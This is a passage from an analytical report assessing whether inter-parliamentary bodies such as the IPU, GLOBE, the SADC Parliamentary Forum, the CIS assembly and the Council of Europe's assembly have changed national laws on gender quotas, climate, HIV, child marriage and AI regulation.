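The IPU's work on women's representation is more recent and aims more directly at national politics. Women legislators began meeting separately at IPU conferences in 1978. In 1994, according to Kissling, the IPU adopted a plan of action to bring more women into politics, in preparation for the UN's 1995 women's conference in Beijing. The IPU held a follow-up conference in 1997 and set up a group of men and women to promote gender equality in its work.

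The IPU also counts women in politics and has data going back to 1945. Women held 11 per cent of parliamentary seats in 1995 and just over 27 per cent in 2025, according to the IPU's *Impact Report 2025*. No parliament had equal numbers of women and men in 1995. By 2025 six had reached parity or better in their single or lower chamber, including Rwanda, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and Bolivia then became the seventh. But women's share of seats grew in 2025 at the slowest rate in nearly a decade. Even at the average pace since 1995, about half a percentage point a year, worldwide parity would take more than forty years.

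The IPU has more power inside its own Assemblies, where it takes votes away from parliaments that repeatedly send single-sex delegations. Women made up 37.2 per cent of the legislators at its 2025 Assemblies, about ten points more than in parliaments generally. The penalty may explain some of this gap, but women may also be more interested in IPU work than their male colleagues, or parliaments may send them more often.

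A country can have more women legislators without changing any law, because voters and parties can change their minds. Gender quotas are therefore better evidence of whether national rules converged. The IPU calls quotas particularly effective at increasing women's representation.

### How quota laws spread

*International Politics and the Spread of Quotas for Women in Legislatures* (Bush, 2011) counts five countries with quotas of any kind before the 1970s and more than a hundred by the time it was written. Some countries reserve seats for women and others require parties to nominate a certain share of women, and Bush calls both legal quotas. In a third group, individual parties adopt quotas voluntarily.

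The laws converged less than the total suggests. Nepal set its quota at 5 per cent in 1990 and South Korea chose 50 per cent in 2004, though 30 per cent is the most common figure. France reduces public funding for parties that miss the target, whereas Brazil makes them leave the seats open. Many developing countries adopted legal quotas, but the United States and some other rich democracies did not seriously consider them. Bush therefore describes both a spread of quotas among poorer countries and a divergence between poorer and richer ones.

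Quotas for women also predate the IPU's plan of action. Pakistan's 1956 constitution reserved 10 of 310 seats for women, and in the 1980s left-leaning parties in countries such as Germany and Sweden adopted their own quotas. In 1989 the Ebert Foundation, which is linked to Germany's Social Democrats, paid for seminars and booklets in Argentina about the German party's experience. Argentina passed a quota law in 1991, three years before the IPU's plan. Many other countries passed theirs after both the plan and the Beijing conference, so the timing doesn't show whether the plan influenced them.

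Bush tested several explanations for why countries adopt quotas with an event history analysis, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a country adopts its first quota in a given year. The data covered 165 countries between 1970 and 2006 and left out long-established rich democracies. The analysis counted national legal quotas and a few cases in which the only party that mattered adopted one. It controlled for democracy, Islamic heritage, years since women won the vote, and the share of countries in the region that already had quotas.

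| Change in a country's circumstances | Estimated change in likelihood of adopting a quota | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A UN peace operation that promotes democracy is present | +157% | −9% to +457% |
| International observers monitored the last election | +147% | +13% to +347% |
| Yearly foreign aid rises from $14 million to $155 million | +214% | +22% to +664% |
| The number of international women's organisations in the country rises from 5 to 24 | +73% | −31% to +286% |

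These effects are large, but their margins of error are very wide. The estimate for peace operations narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Bush warns that quotas, observers and peace operations all became more common after the Cold War, so some of the relationship could be coincidental.

Bush treats inviting election observers as a sign that a government wants to look democratic, not as a cause of quotas. Adopting a quota is another way to look democratic. Donors did not make quotas a formal condition of aid, but leaders who depended on aid had reason to please donors.

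In Jordan, for example, foreign aid had long paid for about a quarter of the government's budget, and King Abdullah II wanted closer ties with the West. In 2003 he decreed that six of the 110 seats in parliament be reserved for women. Jordanian women had already campaigned for a quota without success.

The pressure was more direct in Kosovo, where the UN mission that ran the territory required parties in 2000 to give women 30 per cent of the first fifteen places on their candidate lists. Some of the women who won seats later resigned in protest at what they called an unfair international imposition. Bush also traces Afghanistan's decision in 2004 to reserve 27 per cent of lower-house seats for women. Afghan leaders controlled much of the drafting of their constitution, but foreign experts were influential on women's rights.

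### Women's movements, Beijing and the IPU

Women's movements may have mattered more than Bush's table suggests. In a simpler model, without aid, observers and peace operations, countries with more international women's organisations were significantly more likely to adopt quotas. The number of international organisations is also a crude measure of local activism. Bush argues that activists helped persuade the UN and aid agencies to care about women's representation, so some of the effect of aid and peace operations may be an indirect effect of activism.

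Latin America was an exception to the general pattern. Women's organisations and previous experience of democracy predicted quotas there, while UN peace operations were negatively associated with them. Bush explains that many of the region's peace operations were in the early 1990s, before quotas became part of the standard advice to new democracies. Bush also mentions that Parlatino, the Latin American Parliament, helped women who were campaigning for quotas. Parlatino is a regional assembly of legislators with far fewer members than the IPU. This is some evidence that an inter-parliamentary body can help, in a region where strong domestic campaigns could make use of it.

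Bush's model has no variable for the IPU, and a useful one would be hard to add. A plan of action addressed to every member parliament at once cannot explain why Jordan adopted a quota and another country did not. The same is true of the Beijing conference. Both might have made quotas more likely everywhere, but a comparison between countries would not detect this.

A better test would compare countries whose delegates attended the IPU's women's meetings in the 1990s with similar countries whose delegates did not, and check whether the delegates later sponsored quota bills. It would also need to account for how many women each parliament already had, since parliaments with more women could send more of them.

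I suspect the IPU's statistics had more influence than its resolutions. Bush points out that organisations promoting democracy compete for government money and need neutral, numerical measures of progress, such as the number of women in parliament. The IPU publishes that number for nearly every country, and Bush also uses it. A minister who wants to impress donors can expect them to look at it. This would make the IPU useful to the bodies that offered money and advice, even if nobody read its resolutions.

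### Legislators and climate change

The IPU's own record on climate is weaker. It helps parliaments implement the Paris Agreement, and in 2025 it ran online events in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The previous evidence that a law followed from its climate meetings was one set of amendments in Andorra. The IPU doesn't keep its own list of climate laws, and its website directs readers to a database at the London School of Economics (LSE).

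GLOBE is a network of legislators that works only on the environment. Members of the US Congress, the European Parliament and the Japanese and Russian legislatures founded it in 1991, before the Rio Earth Summit. Al Gore and John Kerry were among the founders. GLOBE avoids two of the problems that sceptics see in the IPU, because it has a single subject and has often worked with a small group of important countries.

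From the mid-2000s GLOBE International brought together about a hundred legislators twice a year from the G8 countries and five large emerging economies. In 2009 a forum in Copenhagen adopted principles for national climate laws, which the US congressman Ed Markey and a Chinese legislator presented. According to GLOBE, the participants agreed to promote the principles through legislation at home, which is a more specific promise than IPU delegates usually make. From 2010 GLOBE also gave direct support to its national chapters.

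Climate laws did multiply. GLOBE Legislators' *Climate Change Laws of the World* (2025) gives the number of laws and policies as 54 in 1997, 426 in 2009, 804 in 2014 and more than 5,000 in 2025. Some of the hundredfold increase that GLOBE reports must come from counting more countries. GLOBE and LSE's first study covered only 16 large economies (LSE's *Results of first climate legislation study launched*), and the 2015 edition covered 99 countries, whereas the current database is worldwide.

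GLOBE says its members played a "central role" in creating these laws. But more than half of the 804 laws and policies in the 2014 count already existed when the Copenhagen forum adopted its principles. The briefing describes a dozen examples without tracing any to a GLOBE text. It says many framework laws follow Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding targets and created an independent committee to advise the government. If so, those laws are alike because countries copied Britain. GLOBE may have helped them learn about the British law, but the briefing gives no example of this.

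Other laws have a documented link to treaties. Uganda's 2021 act gives the Paris Agreement the force of law, and Chile's 2022 framework law refers to the country's international commitments.

### What drives climate laws

Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, studied 419 laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012. They tried to explain the number of laws each country passed each year by three international factors:

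- how many climate laws all the other countries had already passed;
- whether the year fell between 1998 and 2001, just after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries;
- whether the country was hosting the annual UN climate conference or had done so in the previous two years.

They also controlled for domestic factors such as income and democracy, for lasting differences between countries, and for anything that affected all countries in a given year.

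Their main conclusion is that laws spread from country to country. A country tended to pass more climate laws when other countries had passed more. I don't think the estimate shows that laws spread, though it would be good news for an assembly where legislators compare laws if they did.

In any one year, every country faces almost the same number of foreign laws, and the numbers differ only because each country's total excludes its own laws. The model also removes whatever all countries have in common that year, so the estimate depends on the difference between countries with few laws of their own and countries with many. A country that has already legislated on energy, transport and forests has less left to do, so it would pass fewer new laws. The model would record this as weaker diffusion even if no government was influenced by foreign laws.

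The size of the estimate supports this reading. Taken literally, the estimate means that one extra law anywhere in the other 62 countries would raise the number of laws a country can expect to pass by about 17 per cent, and ten extra laws would multiply it by almost five. That is hard to believe. The same result can also be read as each law a country already has reducing the number of new ones by about 15 per cent, which is much more plausible.

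The copying of Britain's act suggests that climate laws do spread. But Fankhauser and colleagues' regression cannot show how much, and they say that it does not distinguish peer pressure from learning.

The Kyoto estimate has a similar problem, because the variable has the same value for every country in a given year. The same paper also compares the average number of laws per country per year in industrialised countries, which had binding obligations under Kyoto, with the average in other countries. This comparison is simpler and more informative.

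| Period | Industrialised countries | Other countries | p-value of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–1993 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1994–1997 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 1998–2001 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2002–2005 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 2006–2009 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Countries with and without Kyoto targets legislated at about the same rate before the protocol. Afterwards the countries with targets moved ahead, and the others caught up from 2010. We would expect this pattern if a binding treaty encouraged legislation, but it isn't proof, because the countries with targets were industrialised and richer, and might have acted sooner anyway. Still, the rise after 2010 among countries without targets shows that governments will pass many climate laws without a legal obligation.

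Hosting a UN climate conference was associated with roughly twice as many new climate laws in that year and the next two. Fankhauser and colleagues found no significant increase in the two years before a conference, which makes it less likely that countries volunteer to host when they already have laws on the way. Japan and Mexico both passed major climate laws within a few years of hosting.

From 2010, the host country's parliament typically also hosted GLOBE's annual summit, so some of the apparent effect of hosting could come from legislators meeting there. It could equally come from press coverage or from the government's wish not to look inactive in front of its guests. The study has no variable for GLOBE or the IPU, even though GLOBE helped to assemble the data. Mexico would be a good case for separating these explanations because it hosted the conference in 2010 and passed its General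 Law on Climate Change in 2012. Researchers could check whether the bill's sponsors had been active in GLOBE and when they started drafting.

The data have other limits. The database keeps only the latest version of an amended law and does not record repeals, such as Australia's in 2014. It also counts all laws equally, although Indonesia has 27 and China puts its main climate provisions into a few powerful documents.

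In a companion study, *The political economy of passing climate change legislation*, Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015) looked at domestic causes. They found no significant difference overall between left-wing and right-wing governments in passing climate laws. Democracies were less likely to pass them just before an election, and a strong executive made them easier to pass because it could take on vested interests. The last finding supports the sceptics' view that legislators returning from a conference still depend on their government.

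GLOBE staff have emphasised influence in the opposite direction. Townshend and Matthews (2013), in *National climate change legislation*, argue that domestic laws make governments more ambitious in international negotiations. If they are right, a new treaty and many similar laws could appear together because the laws helped produce the treaty.

In 2014 the company that ran GLOBE's secretariat went bankrupt, and the network had to rebuild under new leadership. GLOBE nevertheless reports an "extraordinary surge" of climate lawmaking after the 2015 Paris Agreement. If GLOBE had been driving this legislation, one might have expected a slowdown, especially in countries where it had been supporting a national chapter. The size of the surge is uncertain because the number of countries covered changed, and members could have continued their work without a secretariat. Even so, climate lawmaking evidently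 didn't depend on GLOBE having a stable organisation.

LSE's more recent research in *Climate Change Laws of the World* identifies nine ways in which climate framework laws can have an effect once they exist. Some are written into the laws and others are more diffuse, such as giving campaigners a stronger basis for their demands. It also describes how governments can use a law as an excuse for inaction. A forum that measured its success by counting new laws could miss such inaction.

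### The three issues compared

The table applies the four attribution tests to each issue. For climate, it includes GLOBE because there is little evidence about the IPU alone.

| Test | Arbitration | Quotas for women | Climate laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Mostly passes. The IPU's draft came four years before the Hague court, although other campaigners had already proposed one. | Mixed. The 1994 plan came before many quota laws, but after Argentina's and Pakistan's. | Weak. More than half of the laws and policies counted in 2014 existed before GLOBE adopted its principles. |
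| Shared wording | Partial. The designs are similar, but Kissling and Tedoldi cite no shared phrases. | Not shown. Many quotas are 30 per cent, but the UN mission in Kosovo used that figure too. | Not shown. GLOBE itself names Britain's 2008 act as the usual model. |
| Documented route | Passes. Descamps sent the draft to governments and then worked on the court at The Hague. | Weak for the IPU. Bush documents routes through aid, UN missions and a German party foundation. | Weak. Legislators promised to promote GLOBE's principles, but GLOBE's briefing traces no law to them. |
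| Comparison with those not exposed | Unhelpful. Russia had no legislators in the IPU, yet its Tsar called the conference. | Not tested. Bush's model has no measure of contact with the IPU. | Not tested. The effect of hosting a UN conference may include GLOBE's summits, but nobody has separated them in these studies. |

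## Assemblies that draft model laws and treaties

The IPU's work on arbitration was most effective when it gave governments a draft to negotiate from. Several regional assemblies now routinely write model laws or press for treaties, though they have no more power over national law than the IPU. If recommendations work when something stronger accompanies them, these assemblies should have changed more laws than the IPU has.

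### How southern African parliaments write a model law

The SADC Parliamentary Forum, founded in 1996, is an organisation of national parliaments from the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of 16 countries. Its model laws cover HIV (2008), child marriage (2016) and gender-based violence, among other subjects.

The child marriage text took about a year. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, says work started in 2015 with consultations across the region, which included legislators, human rights commissions, campaign groups and victims of child marriage. The Forum's plenary considered a draft in Namibia that November. Campaign groups and legal drafters from the member states then reviewed it, and the plenary adopted the revised text on 3 June 2016, according to UNFPA's report of the vote. An IPU resolution takes about as long to produce, but it doesn't normally go to the people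 who draft national bills.

The model law sets a minimum marriage age of 18 with no exceptions and includes protections for children who are already married. The plenary's vote does not give it legal force. Boemo Sekgoma, the Forum's secretary general, explained in 2023 that most SADC countries are dualist, so regional norms are only persuasive until a national parliament enacts them. The Forum therefore also works with UNFPA and the women's rights organisation Equality Now to help countries write the model law into national law, as Magadza (2023) reported from a meeting in Johannesburg.

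The Forum can do little about parliaments that ignore the help. In May 2025, South African legislator Mente's *Motion on Slow Implementation of Model Law on Eradicating Child Marriage* (2025) listed persistent gaps in legislation, enforcement, coordination and funding. It called on parliaments to urge their governments to move faster, but the motion was non-binding, like the model law itself. South Africa's own marriage law still let some people under 18 marry with consent.

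### Two model laws on HIV

The SADC Parliamentary Forum's first model law, the *Model Law on HIV in Southern Africa* (2008), had modest aims. Its preamble describes model legislation as a possible "yardstick for legislative review" and notes that many states in the region had already legislated on HIV or were doing so. Any count of HIV laws passed after 2008 would therefore include some that would have passed without the model law.

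Where its use is documented, the text served as a checklist. Mozambique's parliament compared an HIV bill with the model law and human rights conventions. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports parliaments abroad, helped with this and arranged for people living with HIV to comment on the bill. Mozambique passed an HIV law in 2009 and replaced it in 2014.

In Malawi, legislators used the model law to oppose what the SADC Parliamentary Forum's *Malawi MPs use SADC Model Law on HIV* calls the "bad parts" of an HIV bill. The act that Malawi passed in November 2017 left out proposals for compulsory testing and for new crimes of exposing others to HIV. Malawian women's groups and lawyers had campaigned against the same proposals, so the model law was only part of the reason. Somebody who searched the act for wording from the model law would miss this influence,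 because it consisted of removing clauses.

An earlier text had much more visible effects. In 2004 a project funded by the US government produced a model HIV law for West and Central Africa at a workshop in N'Djamena, Chad, whose participants included legislators. Eba, a specialist in HIV law, says that only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Angola, Burundi and Equatorial Guinea) had HIV-specific laws before November 2005, and that the N'Djamena text "transformed the legislative landscape". By 2014 more than two dozen countries had such laws. Eba says countries choose this type of law because one act can deal with prevention, treatment and research together, whereas amending a long list of existing laws is slow.

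This is a better result than any in the IPU's follow-up reports if the only goal is to make laws more alike. But Human Rights Watch (2008), in *Capacity building workshop human rights and gender HIV legal framework*, objected that several provisions of the N'Djamena text violated international human rights law, and asked countries to revise the laws that had followed it. The most disputed provision criminalized HIV transmission so broadly that critics thought a court could apply it to a mother who infected her baby. Parliaments that adopt a complete draft to save time are likely to copy its mistakes. According to Johnson, the southern African parliaments took a human rights-based approach in their own model law. Their text was better, but it seems to have spread less.

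### Which countries changed their marriage laws

Assessments of the child marriage model law vary. On the law's tenth anniversary, Equality Now (2026) wrote that most SADC countries had made "significant strides" in bringing their laws into line with it. Equality Now (2023) had praised some countries but reported "little or no progress" in others, and in November 2025 Inter Press Service called the model law's incorporation into national law uneven. Equality Now helps to promote the model law, so its admissions of slow progress are more persuasive than its praise.

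Four countries show what the reforms look like and how they fit with the adoption of the model law in June 2016.

| Country | What changed | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malawi | A 2015 act set the marriage age at 18. In February 2017 parliament amended the constitution, which had still allowed marriage from 15 with parental consent. | The act came before the model law, the amendment eight months after it |
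| Zimbabwe | The Constitutional Court outlawed marriage under 18 in January 2016. The Marriages Act of 2022 put the rule into statute. | The ruling came before, the act six years after |
| Mozambique | A 2019 act banned unions with anyone under 18 and introduced prison terms for adults who enter them. | Three years after |
| Zambia | A 2023 amendment set the age at 18 and applied it to customary marriages. | Seven years after |

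All four now match the model law's main rule, but almost any reform of this kind would. The African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child, a 1990 treaty, already required states to set the marriage age at 18. African countries outside SADC were also tightening their laws. The Gambia banned child marriage in July 2016 and Sierra Leone in 2024, though neither had a vote in the Forum. The wording and the comparison between parliaments are therefore weak evidence that the model law caused these reforms.

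Malawi has a documented link to the Forum, but Malawi may have influenced the Forum rather than the reverse. UNFPA says that Joseph Njobvuyalema, a Malawian legislator, introduced the model law in the plenary. Malawi had passed its own act in 2015, the year before, so its delegates may have been offering the region a law they already had. The act also gave Malawi an obvious reason to amend a constitution that contradicted it. In Zimbabwe, the court had settled the main question before the Forum voted.

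Mozambique is the most promising case. Its law came after the model law, it covers penalties as well as the age limit, and Mozambican legislators had used one of the Forum's texts before. A committee report citing the model law would make the case much stronger. Matching provisions for children who are already married would also be better evidence than a matching age limit of 18. In late 2025 Equality Now and the Forum launched a policy brief on those provisions, which suggests that many parliaments had left them out.

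### Model laws in the former Soviet Union

The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States (IPA CIS) should have an easier job, because its members are parliaments of former Soviet republics, which inherited similar legal systems, and many of their lawyers can work in Russian. It has adopted several hundred model laws and other texts since the early 1990s. IPA CIS's *Heads of CIS Parliaments Adopted Number of Documents at 58th Plenary Session* lists texts adopted on one day in April 2025, including ones on radioactive waste, land valuation and the obligations of someone who publicly promises a reward.

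There seems to be no published count of how many of the model laws became national law. An assembly with a good adoption record would probably publish it. Andrey Klishas, who chairs the Russian upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, has said it is important to assess how countries implement the model laws, according to IPA CIS. The parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance, has the same problem. It plans model laws on AI in a new five-year programme, and Belarus.by quotes the head of the Belarusian delegation urging that all its model laws be written into national law.

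The best-known success is a model civil code that the IPA CIS adopted in three parts between 1994 and 1996. Lawyers from several republics wrote it with advice from Dutch and other Western scholars. By 1999 Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Belarus and Tajikistan had passed all or large parts of civil codes that closely resemble it. They needed new codes urgently because Soviet law did not provide for a market economy.

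Whether the assembly's vote mattered is less clear. Some of the Moscow lawyers behind the model also worked on Russia's own code, so the two would have been alike even without the assembly's recommendation. Georgia and Azerbaijan had the same Soviet background but worked with German advisers, and their codes draw more on German law. This suggests that a country's choice of advisers mattered more than the assembly's endorsement, although governments may have chosen advisers who favoured the kind of law they already wanted.

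### The model law on AI

The IPA CIS adopted its *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence Technologies* in April 2025. An informatics institute at Belarus's National Academy of Sciences developed the text. Legislators from eight countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Armenia, took part in the committee that approved the draft in March, according to IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025). The institute's notice, UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025), says the assembly would send the model law to the member parliaments "for implementation in the national legislation".

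*Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) explains that existing rules covered particular uses of AI, and that a model law could prepare the way for comprehensive national statutes. The issues it raises include discrimination, liability for harm, and whether an AI system could have legal personality. These mostly concern AI in general, so a parliament worried about the most capable models would need additional rules.

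Kazakhstan passed a general AI law in November 2025, seven months after the vote, but Kazakh deputies had begun work on the bill in 2024, before the assembly had adopted anything. Kazakh legislators also sat on the committee that approved the model law, so either text could have influenced the other. Comparing successive drafts of both texts would reveal more than comparing dates. No national AI law has a documented origin in the model law so far, although eighteen months is a short time to expect one.

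### What the Council of Europe's assembly asked for

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has the most developed system for turning recommendations into treaties. Its Parliamentary Assembly makes recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. The Committee must reply to each recommendation, and it decides which treaties to adopt.

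The Assembly had a major success in its first year. In September 1949 it sent governments an outline of a human rights convention, with a list of rights and a court to enforce them. Fourteen months later, governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights. It contained most of the listed rights, but governments made the court's jurisdiction optional and left the rights to property, education and free elections for a later protocol. As with the IPU's arbitration drafts, governments adopted much of the text and resisted the parts that would constrain them most.

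The Assembly's first request on AI was much vaguer. *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2017) proposed guidelines on several subjects, including the use of AI by courts and the need to keep every machine under human control. It also asked governments to finish modernising their data protection convention, which they had already been working on for six years, but it did not ask for an AI treaty.

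The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers agreed with the "general thrust" of the Assembly's recommendations. Its reply, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), mostly described work in progress and added that the data protection committee would look more closely at AI in 2018 and 2019. In December 2018 another Council of Europe body adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, and in January 2019 the data protection committee published guidelines on AI. Both documents fit the Assembly's requests, but neither is legally binding, so at this stage the recommendations had led, at most, to more non-binding documents.

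Governments were already considering a treaty when the Assembly asked for one. In September 2019 the ministers set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted in October 2020, welcomed the committee's work and recommended a legally binding instrument covering the whole life cycle of AI systems and applying to everyone involved. A companion resolution of the same title added that large private companies should be subject to democratic oversight.

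The recommendation arrived before governments had decided whether the framework should be binding. In May 2021 the ministers gave priority to a legal framework that could include a binding instrument, and planned to start negotiations within a year. If the Assembly influenced the decision to have a treaty, it probably did so then. But the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021) does not credit the Assembly. It responds to the request for a binding instrument by quoting the ministers' own decision and citing the committee's feasibility study.

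The Assembly had endorsed five principles: transparency, fairness, human responsibility for decisions, safety and security, and privacy. Most of them appear in the treaty in some form, but that doesn't settle whether the Assembly influenced it. The companion resolution itself noted that governments, companies and campaigners had been working for years towards commonly accepted principles, and the OECD had adopted a similar set in 2019. The treaty's negotiators could have written much the same list without reading the Assembly's texts.

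### What governments decided

A committee of government representatives negotiated the convention at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Observer countries such as the United States and Japan took part, as did Israel, Australia and several Latin American states. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic legislator, represented the Assembly. She could submit comments and speak in the committee's plenary meetings, but she could not attend the drafting group, which was open only to potential parties to the treaty. Ævarsdóttir (2024) wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the group agreed some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the last moment, leaving the plenary "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

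The compromise on scope concerned private companies, which build and run many AI systems. The convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party must address the risks but may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Assembly had wanted public and private activity to be treated equally. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) called the difference "a significant loophole", but accepted that drafters had to accommodate very different legal systems.

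The ministers had sent the Assembly the finished draft on 20 March 2024 and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. The Assembly gave one on 18 April, by 66 votes to none, as *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* records. It proposed eleven amendments. Among other things, they would have:

- removed the exclusion of national defence;
- obliged parties to create mechanisms for banning or suspending uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights;
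- protected whistleblowers;
- given national parliaments a role in reviewing how the treaty is carried out.

None of the Assembly's eleven proposed changes is in the convention, which the ministers adopted that May and which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention still excludes matters of national defence, and it only requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban. The Assembly even failed to get the words "free and fair elections" into an article about protecting democratic processes.

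The Assembly contributed early support for a binding treaty, some principles that many others also favoured, and written comments whose effect is hard to trace. Governments decided whether to negotiate, who took part, what the treaty covered and how far it bound them. Descamps had worked inside the committee on arbitration at The Hague in 1899, but Ævarsdóttir had to wait outside while governments settled the scope of the AI convention, which may partly explain why the Assembly had so little influence on it.

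### A treaty that is not yet in force

The convention had twenty-one signatories by 15 June 2026, when Albania signed, and the total was the same in late October. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists fifteen Council of Europe states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the European Union. The EU signed as a bloc, and fifteen of the nineteen Council of Europe states outside it have signed individually.

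By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe states (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), so it could not enter into force before February 2027.

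The EU's ratification, the only one, changed little in domestic law. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private actors by implementing its AI Act, which it had adopted before the convention opened for signature. If more countries ratify by relying on laws they already have, the treaty will record a convergence in national laws that it did not cause.

The declarations on private actors offer a small test of the Assembly's influence after the negotiations. The Assembly had called on member states to apply the convention fully to companies. Norway promised to do so on the day it signed, and the EU made its similar declaration when it ratified. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. It is encouraging that two of the three declarations match the Assembly's request, but none mentions the Assembly, and Norway and the EU could just as well have wanted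 this all along.

### Harmonising by resolution in South-East Asia

By contrast, the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly (AIPA), made up of South-East Asian legislators, wants its members to have similar laws but mostly doesn't draft them. At its September 2025 meeting in Kuala Lumpur, nine member parliaments reaffirmed their "shared determination to harmonise national laws with regional frameworks", according to its *Joint Communiqué of the Forty Sixth (46th) General Assembly* (2025). They then adopted resolutions on subjects from cybercrime to carbon trading.

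Some of these resolutions include limited support for implementation. The cybercrime resolution encourages parliaments to back ratification of a new UN convention and proposes voluntary benchmarks for progress in legislation and enforcement. Another resolution asks AIPA's secretariat to report every two years on how parliaments have aligned their laws with ASEAN commitments, with the first results due in 2027. AIPA also asked the secretariat to explore producing a legislative handbook on green and blue economies, which would be closer to a draft law than anything else on the list.

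Consensus limits what AIPA can take on. Cambodia proposed a resolution on regional solidarity that referred to its dispute with Thailand, but it went no further after Thailand objected. In the IPU, a majority could have outvoted one objector. AIPA's members also have very different legal systems. Singapore and Malaysia inherited English common law, while Vietnam and Laos are one-party states with codes in the civil law tradition. Writing a single model statute for all of them would be difficult, which may be why AIPA prefers resolutions. Any difference between its results and southern Africa's could therefore come from the legal systems rather than the type of text.

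### Which conditions go with adoption

The table compares these cases on the four conditions. "Partly" under legal tradition means that most of the countries share a tradition but some important ones do not.

| Text | Shared legal tradition | Complete draft | Outside money or expertise | Treaty body | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N'Djamena model law on HIV (2004) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Many similar laws, some with harmful clauses |
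| SADC model law on HIV (2008) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Legislators used it to check bills in at least two countries |
| SADC model law on child marriage (2016) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Several reforms, with other causes in most cases |
| CIS model civil code (1994–96) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At least seven similar codes |
| CIS model law on AI (2025) | Yes | Yes | Drafting by a Belarusian institute | No | No law traced to it |
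| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Partly | No, general duties only | Little | Yes, once in force | 21 signatures, one ratification |
| AIPA resolutions (2025) | No | No | Little | No | Too early to say |

Governments widely adopted two texts, the N'Djamena text and the civil code. In both cases, they got a complete draft and outside experts at a time when they badly wanted a law and did not have one. This unmet demand may have mattered most. African governments were facing an epidemic, and the new post-Soviet states needed rules for private property and contracts. The demand predated the drafts, which gave governments a quick way to meet it. Some of the adoption was what Holzinger and Knill call independent response, but so many laws resembled one particular text that the drafts probably affected what governments enacted.

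The assemblies' own contribution is hard to determine. The N'Djamena text came out of a donor's workshop rather than a vote by a standing assembly, yet it spread further than the model law the SADC Forum formally adopted. Some of the people who drafted the civil code were also drafting Russia's. In both cases, the draft and the experts might have been enough without an assembly. The treaty body is the one condition that none of these cases tests properly, because the AI convention's treaty body is not yet operating.

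Even a model law and a court order together may not change national law. Tanzania's marriage act let girls marry at 15 with parental consent. In July 2016, a month after the Forum adopted its model law, the High Court found this unconstitutional and gave the government a year to raise the age to 18. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2019. Because Tanzania belongs to SADC, its legislators could also use the Forum's model law and had an offer of help from UNFPA and Equality Now, but parliament still had not changed the act at the end of 2024.

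## What happened after the IPU's 2024 resolution on AI

The IPU's Assembly in Geneva unanimously adopted a resolution on AI on 17 October 2024. The resolution offered parliaments no model law, treaty or money, so it is a good example of a recommendation issued on its own. Two years is a short time for legislation, but there are already national laws to compare with the resolution. South Korea passed a general AI law ten weeks after the vote, and five other countries had done the same by the end of 2025.

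### What the resolution asks parliaments to do

The IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024) has 25 operative paragraphs. The most important one for national law calls on parliaments to "adopt or maintain strong legal frameworks" for AI. The next paragraph recommends that these frameworks require transparency, hold public and private users of AI accountable, and provide recourse for people whose rights AI has violated. The resolution also urges legislation against deepfake intimate images (realistic fake sexual pictures of real people). It calls for standards that make companies disclose how they use data and how their AI systems make decisions.

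Most of the other paragraphs have little to do with legislation. They encourage parliaments to debate AI, train their members, inform the public, get more girls into science, and prepare workers for automation. The resolution sets no deadline for any of this.

The resolution says almost nothing about severe risks. Its closest reference is a call for international cooperation on "mitigating risks to humanity", and the only method that paragraph gives is reducing technological disparities between countries. The resolution does not mention dangerous capabilities, testing before release, or losing control of an AI system. One paragraph calls for cybersecurity standards, but these would protect AI systems from attack rather than protect people from attacks that use AI.

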